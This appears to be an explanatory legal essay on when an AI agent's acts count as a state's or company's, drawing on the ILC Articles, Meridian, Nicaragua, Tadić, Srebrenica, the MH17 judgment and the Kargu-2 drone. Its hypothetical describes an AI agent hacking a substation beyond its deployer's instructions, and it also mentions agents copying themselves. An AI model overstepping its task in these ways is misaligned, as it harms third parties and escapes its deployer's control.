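# When an AI agent's actions count as those of a state or a company

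## What it means for a state or a company to act

Attribution of conduct is the legal finding that an act counts as the act of a particular state or company, which then has to answer for it. Judges, arbitrators and governments developed the rules over more than a century with officials, soldiers, militias, directors and employees in mind. The rules fit AI agents awkwardly. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and acts towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction.

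Suppose an AI agent breaks into a power company and shuts down a substation. Investigators trace it to an account at a small security firm in a neighbouring country. The firm is the agent's deployer, the company that put it to use. Its director says staff asked the agent only to survey the power company's public systems. The developer, which built the model, says it sold access and gave no orders. The neighbouring government buys the firm's reports, but its spokesman says the firm is a private business, and all three statements may be true.

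### States

States and companies exist only in law, so somebody else has to do everything they do. According to the International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body of jurists that wrote the modern rules for states, a state acts only when a person or group does something or fails to do it. The general rule, as the Commission stated it, is that a state answers for its organs of government and for people who act under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. International law does not make a state answer for people or companies merely because they are its nationals or on its register, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

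The Commission adopted the detailed rules, the Articles on State Responsibility, in August 2001 after nearly 45 years of work. States have never turned the Articles into a treaty, but they treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as binding. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) cites a UN compilation of 163 cases between 2001 and January 2016 in which courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles a total of 392 times.

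Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A naval exercise is attributable to the state but usually breaches no obligation. If a private gang ransacks an embassy, the attack is not, as such, an act of the state where it happens.

Most of the work then falls to a handful of articles on attribution. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is the state's act, whether the organ is a ministry, an army, a court or a town police force. Article 5 covers bodies outside the state's own structure that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm whose guards run a prison. Under Article 7 the act remains the state's even if the organ or empowered body exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions, so long as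 it acted in its official capacity. Article 8 concerns private people, whose conduct becomes the state's when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Article 9 deals with people who take over governmental functions in the absence of the authorities, as the Revolutionary Guards did when they ran immigration checks at Tehran airport just after Iran's revolution. Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges and adopts conduct as its own after the event. (Articles 6 and 10, on organs lent to another state and on successful rebel movements, matter little for AI agents.)

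Whether a case falls under Article 7 or Article 8 matters because disobedience has different effects under each. The standard authority for Article 7 is the Caire case, which the International Law Commission (2007) summarises in its commentary. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to the local barracks and shot him. Mexico was held responsible for the killing, even on the assumption that the officers had acted outside their competence, because they had used their official status and the means that came with it. Chen and colleagues give the modern example of a military cyber officer who disables another state's power grid from official infrastructure without authorisation, which is still an act of the state.

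The Commission considers that a state giving lawful instructions to people outside its organs, such as private contractors, does not generally take on the risk that they will carry out the instructions unlawfully. If a contractor goes further than the instructions, the test is whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if the state had effective control of the operation, the conduct counts as the state's even if the contractor ignored instructions. International courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. The International Court of Justice has asked for effective control of the specific operation, while the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted overall control of an organised armed group.

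The status of whoever launched the agent nearly decides the substation case. If a military officer launched it on duty, the power company's government has a short argument under Articles 4 and 7. If an employee of the security firm launched it, that government needs Article 8, which requires the state's instructions, direction or control to relate to the wrongful conduct itself. The neighbouring state's purchase of the firm's reports will not be enough. Article 8 also covers only a "person or group of persons". An AI agent is neither, so on the ordinary reading the state must be linked to the people at the firm, and only through them to the software.

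### Companies

A company acts through its directors, employees and legal agents. A legal agent is a person or company that can legally act for another, called the principal, as a broker does when signing contracts for a client. At least in countries that follow English law, the best-known account of how the acts of directors, employees and agents become the company's is Lord Hoffmann's in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), a Privy Council appeal from New Zealand.

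Meridian was a fund manager in Hong Kong. Its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager, Ng, used money under its management to help buy 49 per cent of a New Zealand company for NZ$18.2 million, hoping to pay for the purchase out of that company's own cash. New Zealand law required a substantial shareholder to give notice once it knew of its holding. Meridian gave none, and its board and managing director did not know about the purchase. The question was whether Meridian itself knew of the holding because Koo and Ng did.

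In Lord Hoffmann's analysis, "there is in fact no such thing as the company as such", only rules that determine whose acts count as the company's. The primary rules come from the company's constitution and company law, under which a board resolution, for instance, is the company's decision. Other rules apply to everyone, chiefly agency and vicarious liability (liability for another's wrong because of a relationship, such as that between employer and employee). These two sets of rules usually suffice. But some statutes, especially criminal ones, require an act or state of mind of the defendant in person, and neither set gives a sensible result. A judge must then make a special rule by asking whose act or knowledge the legislature meant to count as the company's.

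The New Zealand Court of Appeal had held Meridian liable on the ground that Koo was its "directing mind and will". The Privy Council reached the same result without relying on that label. Because the purpose of the statute was disclosure, the company was taken to know what the person who bought the shares with its authority knew. If only the board's knowledge had counted, boards could have avoided the duty to disclose by not checking what had been bought.

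The approach makes attribution depend on the law that the claimant invokes. Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a lorry driver who kills someone by reckless driving. The company that authorised him to drive is not guilty of manslaughter merely because it did so, though it may well owe damages. *Meridian* also leaves a gap for AI agents, because its special rules choose among human beings, one of whom knew the relevant fact. If the security firm's agent found a password and used it while everyone at the firm was asleep, there may be no human whose knowledge a judge could attribute to the firm.

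### Another's act and one's own fault

So far the defendant has been answering for what someone else physically did. A state or company can also be liable for its own carelessness, and that liability does not require attributing the intruder's act to it.

The 1979 seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran shows that a state can be responsible both for failing to stop other people's acts and for adopting those acts as its own. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants as acting for Iran when they took the building, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and end the seizure. Once Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and other Iranian authorities endorsed it, the continuing occupation became an act of Iran. Thirty years earlier, in the Corfu Channel case, the same court had held Albania responsible because it must have known of mines in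 its waters and warned no one. That finding did not depend on Albania having laid the mines. Lawyers call the general duty to take reasonable steps against harm by others "due diligence".

Companies can be held liable by the same two routes. An employer can be vicariously liable without having done anything wrong, so one that trained and supervised its driver perfectly still pays. To prove negligence, the claimant must show a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and harm that resulted from the failure. The power company might argue that the security firm was negligent because no careful business would run such an agent without limiting what it could reach and having somebody watch it.

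*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the firm cannot defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted the break-in. In the common law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the precise way it came about, and published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions mean that a deployer ought to know of the risk. This argument follows orthodox negligence cases and seems right, but it does not settle which precautions are reasonable, so a firm that had taken every precaution then available might still win. The paper is less neutral on the question of precautions, since it aims to promote an architecture for registering and constraining AI agents.

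### Technical, political and legal attribution

"Attribution" has other meanings outside responsibility law, especially in cybersecurity. Technical attribution is the factual finding of which system, account or operator carried out an act. Political attribution is a government's public declaration of who is to blame. Legal attribution assigns conduct to a state or company under rules like those above. Canada's government distinguishes the three in a statement in the collection of national positions kept by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Canada adds that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution.

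Technical, political and legal attribution can each exist without the other two. Investigators might identify the account, the laptop and the employee who launched the agent against the substation, and find that she did it out of curiosity. Technical attribution would then be complete, but no state would have acted and no minister would need to accuse anyone. Or a minister might blame the neighbouring state based on secret intelligence before the forensic work has begun. Chen and colleagues stress that such a declaration does not by itself entitle the victim to take countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoer stop. Countermeasures require a prior wrongful act that is legally the other state's. Legal attribution without the other two is rarer, but Article 11 allows for it. If the neighbouring government announced that the shutdown was its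 own operation and accepted responsibility, the act would legally be that state's, even if investigators had not identified the server and the victim's ministers had said nothing.

Blycha and colleagues find the same separation in commerce. The protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted it authority. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap".

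### AI agents and legal agents

Computer scientists call software an agent because it acts, whereas in law an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. A legal agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and can bind the principal by acts within the authority that the principal gave or appeared to give. An AI agent may do many of the things a legal agent does, such as booking, buying and negotiating, without being one. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the apparent consensus is that an AI agent cannot be a legal agent at common law. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the subject, describes a computer program as "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent".

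One proposed compromise is to treat agency as a spectrum, so that the more autonomous the software is, the stronger the case for applying agency law. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman takes nearly the opposite view in *We, the Robots?* (2021), arguing that agency stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble, because it presumes that the AI system itself has some responsibility. His objection is strong where a claim depends on the agent's own duties. An AI agent cannot owe duties, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so they have to fall on someone else, such as the deployer. The objection is weaker where the only issue is whether a deployer is bound by a contract that its software made.

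The most obvious difficulty is that an agent can choose its own steps. A user plainly controls a program that calls one fixed function. An agent that chooses whether, when and in what order to act has discretion, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says strains the analogy with a legal agent. A person can therefore set a goal without choosing, or even imagining, the unlawful step, which is what the security firm says happened at the substation. This does not require the software to want anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defines agents as goal-oriented only in the sense that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs.

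AI agents can also be copied, and can sometimes make the copies themselves. Blycha and colleagues therefore include in their definition an agent that another agent has created, "including a copy of itself". An employee is one person, but if a firm started one agent and forty were running by morning, a court would have to decide whether the one that broke in was the firm's agent. *How to Count AIs* treats identifying individual AIs as a separate problem for liability law, and proposes a new legal form, the "A-corp", to solve it.

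Anyone with an account or a downloaded copy of a model can start an agent, so investigators who have identified the model may still not know who is running the agent. Even when all the parties are known, it may be hard to tell which one is the principal. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a test from the legal scholar Anat Lior, who looks at each party's involvement, supervisory power and ability to control the agent directly. Lior accepts that the developer and deployer may both be principals and share liability. In the substation case, these factors point to both the firm, which set the goal, and the developer, which could perhaps have cut off access.

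An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own money or be sued. When an employee does wrong, the victim can pursue the employee if the claim against the employer fails. With an AI agent, the victim has no equivalent person to pursue. Some scholars propose giving AI agents limited legal personhood so that they could make contracts and take responsibility for their conduct, but this would help a victim only if the agent had assets or insurance.

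Chen and colleagues warn that systems operating with little or no human intervention may obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required. That agency is still present, because somebody chose to start the agent, gave it a goal and left it running. Those are human actions and omissions of the sort that the International Law Commission had in mind. It is harder to connect that person's choice to the particular unlawful act that followed, and then to connect the person to a state.

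## Nicaragua, Tadić and Srebrenica: the three tests of state control

The law on when a state is responsible for the acts of private people comes largely from disputes over guerrillas and militias that a government had paid, armed or advised. Judges in those cases have applied three tests of control. Under the complete dependence test, a group counts as part of the state, much as an army does, if it relies on the state for everything and serves as its tool. The effective control test applies to a single operation, and the claimant must prove that the state was running it. The overall control test concerns the state's general part in running an organised armed group. None of these tests is needed if the state gave instructions for the act or adopted it afterwards.

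### The United States and the contras

After the Sandinista movement overthrew the Somoza government in 1979, former members of Somoza's National Guard began raiding Nicaragua from Honduras. A Nicaraguan commander described them as a few small, poorly armed bands that mainly rustled cattle and killed some civilians. In March 1981 President Reagan approved covert CIA activity against the new government. The armed opposition, known as the contras, grew from about 500 fighters in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983.

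Nicaragua sued the United States before the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, which gave its main judgment in 1986. The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra group, the FDN. According to Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, the CIA chose or approved the group's political leaders and general staff. It also gave the group intelligence about Nicaraguan troop movements and small aircraft for reconnaissance and supply drops. Chamorro swore that CIA officers had "ordered" or "instructed" the FDN to use particular tactics, telling it in 1983 to leave farms and crops alone and in 1984 to do the opposite.

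Nicaragua argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy, so every murder and kidnapping they committed was an act of the United States. The Court first asked whether the contras depended on the United States so heavily, and were so firmly under its control, that they were in effect an organ of the US government. If they were, all their operations would have counted as US acts.

The Court did not find a relationship of complete dependence and control between the contras and the United States. The contras went on fighting after Congress stopped military aid in October 1984, so they did not depend on it completely. They had in the early years, but the power to cut off a group's money gives a state only the potential to control it, and the evidence did not show how far the United States had used that potential. Nicaragua's lawyers pointed out that new American funds had preceded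 every contra offensive. The Court replied that an offensive could not start without money, but it did not follow that the United States had provided the money to start that particular offensive, or had planned it.

The Court then set out the test of effective control for the abuses themselves. American participation in financing, organising, training, supplying and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning the whole of their operation was not enough to attribute the abuses to the United States, even if that participation was "preponderant or decisive". Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place, because the contras could well have committed such acts without American control. A government can pay for a raid on a village, and even pick the village, without deciding that the raiders will shoot their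 prisoners.

The judgment is clearer about what falls short of effective control than about what amounts to it. According to the legal scholar Stefan Talmon, the state must be able to control how the operation begins, how it proceeds and how it ends. Mačák's *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* adopts this test and adds that the state must be involved in planning, choosing targets and operational support. The paper treats this involvement as necessary, but after Nicaragua it cannot be sufficient, because the Court assumed the United States was involved in all these ways and still required proof that it had "directed or enforced" the abuses.

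### The acts that did count as American

The Court did attribute some of the violence in Nicaragua to the United States. In early 1984 mines exploded in and around the ports of El Bluff, Corinto and Puerto Sandino. The United States had not warned shipping about them. The Court found that the President had authorised a government agency to lay the mines, and that people paid by the agency had laid them on its instructions, under the supervision of US agents. The CIA called such people "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets" (UCLAs).

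The Court also attributed to the United States a series of raids on ports, oil installations and a naval base. In the worst of them, at Corinto in October 1983, the attackers destroyed five storage tanks and millions of gallons of fuel. Typically, the CIA supplied a "mother ship", the US administration provided speedboats, guns and ammunition, UCLAs carried out the attack, and US nationals helped plan, direct and support it.

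The Court struck two attacks from Nicaragua's list because they did not fit the pattern. One was an air raid on Managua's airport, which another contra group, the ARDE, had claimed. According to a press report, the ARDE had bought the aircraft from the CIA, but there was no evidence that the CIA had planned the raid or that any of its people had taken part. Supplying the aircraft was therefore not enough to attribute the raid to the United States.

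The Court did not say whether it was applying effective control to the UCLAs or treating them as people who had followed instructions. In its commentary on the 2001 Articles, the International Law Commission explains these findings by the "actual participation of and directions given by that State". The scholars Lindsey Cameron and Vincent Chetail read them as a finding of effective control, which would make the UCLAs the only group to have met the test before the Court. On either reading, the UCLAs differed from the contras because there was proof of an American role in each particular attack.

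The Court also held the United States responsible for its own help to the contras, finding that it had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua's affairs by arming and training them. In 1983 the CIA had written a manual on psychological warfare for the FDN. The manual included advice on "neutralizing" judges and officials in front of an assembled crowd and on hiring professional criminals for "jobs". The Court held that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by supplying the manual, but that any killings that followed were the contras' own acts. It did not attribute a second manual, on sabotage, to the United States because only newspaper reports linked it to the CIA.

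### Tadić and the army of the Bosnian Serbs

The question came up again in the criminal trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged at the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia with crimes against Muslims and Croats in north-western Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges were for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, which the tribunal could punish only if the conflict was international. Because the fighting had been between Bosnia's government and Bosnian Serbs, that depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of a foreign state, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (then Serbia and Montenegro). A majority of the trial judges applied the effective control test and acquitted Tadić on those charges.

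In *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999), the appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reversed that ruling. They thought attribution was meant to stop states from using private people to do what state officials may not do and then disowning them. The degree of control required could vary with the facts, and the judges saw no reason to require a high threshold "in each and every circumstance".

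In Tadić, the appeal judges focused on whether the private actors formed an organised group. An organised armed group has a structure, a chain of command, rules and outward symbols of authority. Its members normally follow its leaders instead of acting on their own, so a state with enough control over the group also has a hold on what its members do. The judges therefore required only that the state have overall control of the group. Providing money and equipment is not enough for overall control, and the state must also take part in planning and supervising the group's military operations. But it need not have chosen each target or ordered any particular crime.

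The reasoning does not apply to a person acting alone. No chain of command connects the state's general influence to that person's specific acts, and a state might pay someone for years without being involved in a murder he commits. The tribunal therefore still required either specific instructions for the act or the state's public approval of it afterwards, and it applied the same rule to groups without a military organisation.

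The overall control test would probably have changed the result in Nicaragua, at least for the FDN, if the Court had applied it in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the group, and the Court accepted that American advisers worked closely with it in planning several operations. That looks like enough to meet the tribunal's test, and the United States would then have been responsible for the killings.

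### Article 8 and its commentary

The International Law Commission was finishing its Articles on State Responsibility when the tribunal gave its judgment, and it had to take account of both tests. Article 8, which covers private people who act for a state, ends with the words "in carrying out the conduct". The state's instructions, direction or control must therefore relate to the act complained of, and a general relationship between the person and the state is not enough.

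In its commentary, the International Law Commission agrees with the 1986 Nicaragua judgment on the main point, that a general situation of dependence and support is not enough to attribute conduct to a state. It does not reject Tadić's overall control test outright, but notes that the tribunal was deciding whether individuals were guilty of crimes and which rules of war applied, while the Court in Nicaragua was deciding whether a state was responsible. The Commission says that whether a state's control was sufficient is "a matter for appreciation in each case". Mačák calls that wording "excruciatingly tautological", and it is hard to disagree. The commentary leaves later courts to choose between the tests.

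### Srebrenica

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than seven thousand Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Bosnia had already sued Yugoslavia at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention, and by the time of judgment Serbia was the remaining defendant. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually known as Bosnia v. Serbia, the Court held that the killings were genocide and then had to decide whether Serbia had committed it.

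Neither the Bosnian Serb army nor its political leadership was an organ of Yugoslavia under Yugoslav law. The Court therefore returned to the test it had applied to the contras and stated it more precisely. A group without official status can count as a state organ only if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument. Yugoslavia had given the Bosnian Serb army large-scale support and had continued to pay some of its officers. But the Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb leaderships had at times disagreed over strategy, which the Court took as evidence that the Bosnian Serbs had real but limited independence.

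The remaining basis for attribution was Article 8, under which the Court required proof that Yugoslavia had given instructions, or had exercised effective control, "in respect of each operation in which the alleged violations occurred". Bosnia proved that Yugoslavia had given the army extensive support, but not that anyone in Belgrade had ordered the massacre or directed the operation in which it took place. On the evidence, members of the Bosnian Serb army's staff had decided to kill the men of Srebrenica.

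Bosnia asked the Court to use overall control instead, and the Court refused. One reason was that the tribunal did not need to rule on state responsibility to try Tadić. Whether a war is international is a question about the laws of war, and the test for it need not also decide whether a given massacre was a foreign state's act. Mačák makes the same criticism of the tribunal. The Court also thought that overall control would stretch the connection between a state's own organs and the conduct for which it is responsible almost to breaking point. It refused to relax the rules for genocide, because the same rules of attribution apply to every wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special one.

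The argument about the tribunal's role is sound, but it shows only that the tribunal's ruling did not bind the Court, not that effective control is the better rule for states. According to the summary of his dissent in *Bosnian genocide case*, the Court's Vice-President, Awn Al-Khasawneh, preferred overall control, at least where a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. Serbia had handed over edited records of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, and he thought the Court should have required the unedited ones or, failing that, been readier to draw inferences against Serbia. This objection applies to any demanding test of control, because the best evidence of what a state ordered is usually in that state's own files.

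The International Court of Justice still found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, which concerns what the state itself could have done to stop others, and its duty to co-operate fully with the Yugoslavia tribunal. But Bosnia received no compensation, because it had not shown that the killings would have been averted if Yugoslavia had acted. That reasoning would not have applied if the killings had been Serbia's own acts.

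### Three standards in one article

The judgments leave some doubt about how many standards Article 8 contains. The International Law Commission states that proof of any one of "instructions", "direction" or "control" is enough, yet most of its commentary treats direction and control as one standard, as do many scholars. Mačák argues that there are three separate standards, an argument based mainly on how the text developed.

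A 1974 draft covered only people "acting on behalf of" the state, meaning people the state had in effect appointed for a task. In 1998 James Crawford, who then led the Commission's project, proposed adding people acting under the state's "direction and control", partly because an express instruction to do something unlawful is hard to prove. The drafting committee then changed "and" to "or" so that claimants would not have to prove both. The change would have had no purpose if direction and control were the same thing.

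On Mačák's account, a state gives instructions when it decides that something should be done and tells a private person or group, who accepts a subordinate role, to do it. A single message can be enough, and it need not spell out every detail. If the state is deliberately vague, it bears the risk of how the recipient interprets the message. But the state must have meant to authorise the unlawful conduct. If a state hires a company to test the state's own networks for weaknesses, and employees use their access to attack another country, the attack is not the state's act. A call to unnamed "patriotic" hackers to strike at an enemy is not an instruction either, and a hacking group does not act on instructions merely because it attacks targets the government would have picked.

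He sees direction as a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate group without necessarily ordering each act. He takes a practical indicator from a 2005 subsidies dispute, in which the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that a government's direction of a private body will usually involve "some form of threat or inducement". His main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant and that press investigations have traced to the United States and Israel. According to reports he cites, separate teams wrote it in pieces, probably without knowing its overall purpose, and the organisers contracted some of the work out to cybercriminals. This kind of management seems too continuous to count as an instruction but too distant to count as effective control.

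The drafting history supports Mačák well on whether direction is a separate standard, but it is much less help on what direction requires. The Court's 2007 judgment has only a brief phrase about a state organ providing "the direction pursuant to which" the wrongdoers acted, and the facts of the Stuxnet contracts still come from press reports. A claimant who relied on direction alone would be asking a court to define most of the test.

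### Is effective control too strict for cyber operations?

Scholars who study hacking have particularly criticized the effective control test. A state can give a criminal group money, protection and a list of enemies without running any one intrusion. Reports have described the Russian government as a long-term patron of a cybercrime group, the Russian Business Network, and the Chinese government as a funder of universities allegedly involved in attacks. Mačák concludes that neither relationship would satisfy the test even if the reports were true.

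Scott Shackelford and Richard Andres argue that effective control makes it far too easy for governments to hide their operations, and Shackelford has proposed a more flexible standard close to overall control. Peter Margulies goes further with a "virtual control" test, under which a state that funds or otherwise supports a group would have to prove that it was not responsible for what the group did. Nicholas Tsagourias thinks the existing test can already vary in strictness with the context.

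Mačák replied in 2016 that a looser test would make unfounded accusations easier, and that accusations between states over hacking can escalate quickly. He added that the law of responsibility is designed to make it hard to hold states responsible for private conduct, and that states had shown little interest in changing the test for cyber operations. Without their agreement, a special rule for hackers cannot replace the general one.

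His point about the present law is convincing, since states make customary law and they had not adopted the alternatives. His point about false accusations is weaker. An accuser who relied on overall control would still have to prove support and joint planning, and a government that wants to accuse falsely can do so under any test. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul offer a less flattering explanation, that states keep the high bar because it gives them a "normative safe zone" for their own operations through private groups.

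Overall control might not help the critics much in any case. A state that gave a hacking group malware and co-ordinated its choice of targets would have had the kind of involvement the tribunal had in mind. But the tribunal confined its test to groups with a military-style organisation, which loose collections of hackers rarely have. For them, even the tribunal would have required specific instructions. Mačák sees room for an intermediate test in future, and until one exists he would rely on each state's separate duty of due diligence.

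### Adopting an act afterwards

Article 11 makes a state responsible for private conduct only "if and to the extent" that the state adopts that conduct. The leading example is the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. Shortly before the seizure in November 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini had called on young Iranians to expand their attacks against the United States and Israel with all their might. The International Court of Justice held in 1980 that this call was too general to authorise the specific operation of invading and seizing the embassy, so the seizure itself was not Iran's act.

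About two weeks into the occupation, Khomeini made a declaration that had a different legal effect. He said the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the deposed Shah for trial. From then on the Iranian state was using the occupation to put pressure on the United States, and the Court treated the militants as Iran's agents. The case shows that the rule depends little on the original relationship between the parties. It was enough that Iran had made the militants' continuing act its own, without proof that it had trained, paid or instructed them.

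A state does not adopt an act by praising it, or by admitting that it supported the people who committed it. By the time of the 1986 judgment, the US government was openly acknowledging its aid to the contras, and the Court remarked that the government clearly took responsibility for that aid. But the government had not claimed the contras' kidnappings and murders as its own acts, so its admission made them no easier to attribute to the United States.

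A private group's claim of responsibility is not conclusive either. Chamorro stated that the CIA had told the FDN to claim several of the 1983 and 1984 raids, and that the group "had nothing whatsoever to do" with them. The Court thought his evidence on this point was probably hearsay, but it attributed the raids to the United States on the other evidence.

### Control of territory

"Effective control" has a separate meaning in human rights law. Under Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state owes the Convention's rights to everyone within its jurisdiction. That normally means its own territory, but it extends to foreign land that the state effectively controls through its army or a subordinate local administration. The state must secure the full range of rights there. Such control determines to whom the state owes duties, but it does not by itself make any particular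 act in the area, such as a burglary or a killing by a local gang, the state's own.

In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights considered both kinds of control. In the spring of 2014, armed separatists seized large parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of eastern Ukraine and proclaimed two "people's republics". That July, a missile from a Russian-supplied launcher brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over the area, killing all 298 people on board. Russia denied responsibility for the separatists.

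In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that from 11 May 2014 the separatists were de facto organs of Russia, meaning organs in fact though not in law. It applied the complete dependence test from Nicaragua and repeated some of its wording. In 1986 the International Court of Justice had not been satisfied that all contra operations reflected "strategy and tactics wholly devised" by the United States, or that the Americans had given "direct and critical combat support". The European court found both proved against Russia. Senior members of the Russian military had held command posts in the separatist forces from the outset, and orders on a range of strategic issues had come from Russia. Russia had also supplied weapons on a large scale, including the launcher that brought down MH17, and Russian troops had fired artillery in support of the separatists when they were losing ground in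 the summer of 2014.

Because the separatists counted as Russian organs, their acts fell under Article 4, and nobody had to prove that Russia had instructed them to carry out particular attacks. Khachatryan (2025) writes in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* that Russia is therefore accountable for MH17 whether a Russian officer or a separatist fighter gave the order or pressed the button. The judges explained that any other result would let states avoid their obligations by acting through entities whose independence was "purely fictitious".

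Jurisdiction was a separate question from attribution. Many victims of the shelling and missile strikes lived in places that neither Russia nor the separatists held, so Russia had no effective control of the territory there. The judges nevertheless held that these people were within Russia's jurisdiction, because Russia had planned the attacks over years to take control of Ukrainian land and had thereby exercised authority over the people it attacked. Khachatryan credits the judges with carefully separating the two questions. They mostly did, but they also repeated a line from their earlier decision in the case that attributed to Russia the acts of separatists "in the areas under the effective control" of Russia. Read alone, that line might suggest that holding the land was enough for attribution, but the next paragraph relies on Russia's hold over the separatists themselves.

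The judges also responded differently from those in Bosnia v. Serbia to a state that withheld information. Russia took no part in the final stage and gave no account of its military decisions. The European Court of Human Rights condemned its failure to co-operate and was prepared to draw inferences from it, much as Al-Khasawneh had wanted the judges to do with Serbia's edited records. The court also had a great deal of direct evidence, so its finding does not depend on inferences from Russia's silence. Still, a court's willingness to draw inferences can matter as much to a claimant as the test of control it applies.

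The table sets out what a claimant must prove on each basis, with evidence from the cases.

| Basis | What the claimant must prove | Evidence that meets it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence (Article 4) | The group relies wholly on the state and is merely its instrument | Russia's commanders, orders, weapons and combat support in eastern Ukraine | Aid to the contras, who fought on after it stopped; support for a Bosnian Serb army that kept some independence |
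| Instructions (Article 8) | The state told a private person or group to carry out the conduct | People in a US agency's pay laid mines in Nicaraguan ports on its instructions | Khomeini's general call for attacks on the United States |
| Direction (Article 8, as Mačák reads it) | The state guides a subordinate group over time | Threats or payments that steer what the group does | Encouragement; shared goals |
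| Effective control (Article 8) | The state directed or controlled the specific operation in which the wrong occurred | On one reading, the CIA's planning, direction and support of the raids on Nicaraguan oil installations | Funding, training, weapons, and even general planning and choice of targets |
| Overall control (the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, which the International Court of Justice rejected for state responsibility) | The state supports an organised armed group and helps to plan and supervise its military operations | Yugoslavia's support for the Bosnian Serb army and its part in running the war | Money and equipment alone; any general support for a person acting alone |
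| Adoption (Article 11) | The state acknowledges the conduct and makes it its own | Iran's decision to keep the embassy and the hostages until the United States returned the Shah | Praise; an admission of having given aid |

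## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya: autonomous weapons used by armed forces

The judges in the Nicaragua, Tadić and Srebrenica cases had to ask whether the accused state controlled the fighters, because the fighters did not belong to its army. That question does not normally arise when a state's own soldiers carry out an attack. Some lawyers think autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without further human intervention once switched on, reopen it even for soldiers. The best-known example is a small Turkish drone in Libya, although very little is known about what happened there.

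### What the UN experts reported

In early 2020 the UN-recognised Government of National Accord in Tripoli was fighting forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya who had been trying to capture the capital since April 2019. Turkey supported the government with drones, air defences and military personnel. In late March the government went on the offensive, and Haftar's units in western Libya began to fall back.

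The panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya for the UN Security Council reported in March 2021 that armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down and attacked Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area looking for a target, then flies at it and explodes. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to their operators, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

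After *New Scientist* covered the passage in May 2021, newspapers around the world reported that a drone might have attacked people without a human order for the first time. The panel had described what the weapons were programmed to do, but it cited no particular strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target and named no one a Kargu-2 had killed or wounded.

STM's chief executive told *Nikkei Asia* that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The company's publicity had stressed machine learning and on-board image processing, which is consistent with his statement, because a drone can recognise and follow a vehicle by itself and still need a person to approve the attack. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that an autonomous weapon had quite possibly been used, but left open whether it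 had killed anyone. Loitering munitions that search for targets are not new. Gaeta (2024) notes in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that early ones searched a fixed area for radar systems, while later models can look for many kinds of object, including people.

Nobody has established whether an operator in Libya ever used the Kargu-2 in an autonomous mode, whether it hit anyone, or whether the people launching it were Libyan soldiers, allied militiamen or Turks. Records from the drones and their control stations might settle these questions, but none are public.

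### Whose act a strike would be

Suppose a Kargu-2 did find a lorry on the coast road and blow it up, and the driver was a civilian. If soldiers of the Tripoli government launched the drone, the strike was Libya's act under Article 4, because a state's armed forces are its organs. A claimant would not have to prove that a minister ordered the strike or that a general supervised it, because a soldier's status already establishes the link to the state that the tests of control are used to prove. In Gaeta's view, this holds whatever weapon the soldiers use. The responsibility belongs to Libya rather than to a particular government, so it did not lapse when a new government replaced the Government of National Accord in 2021.

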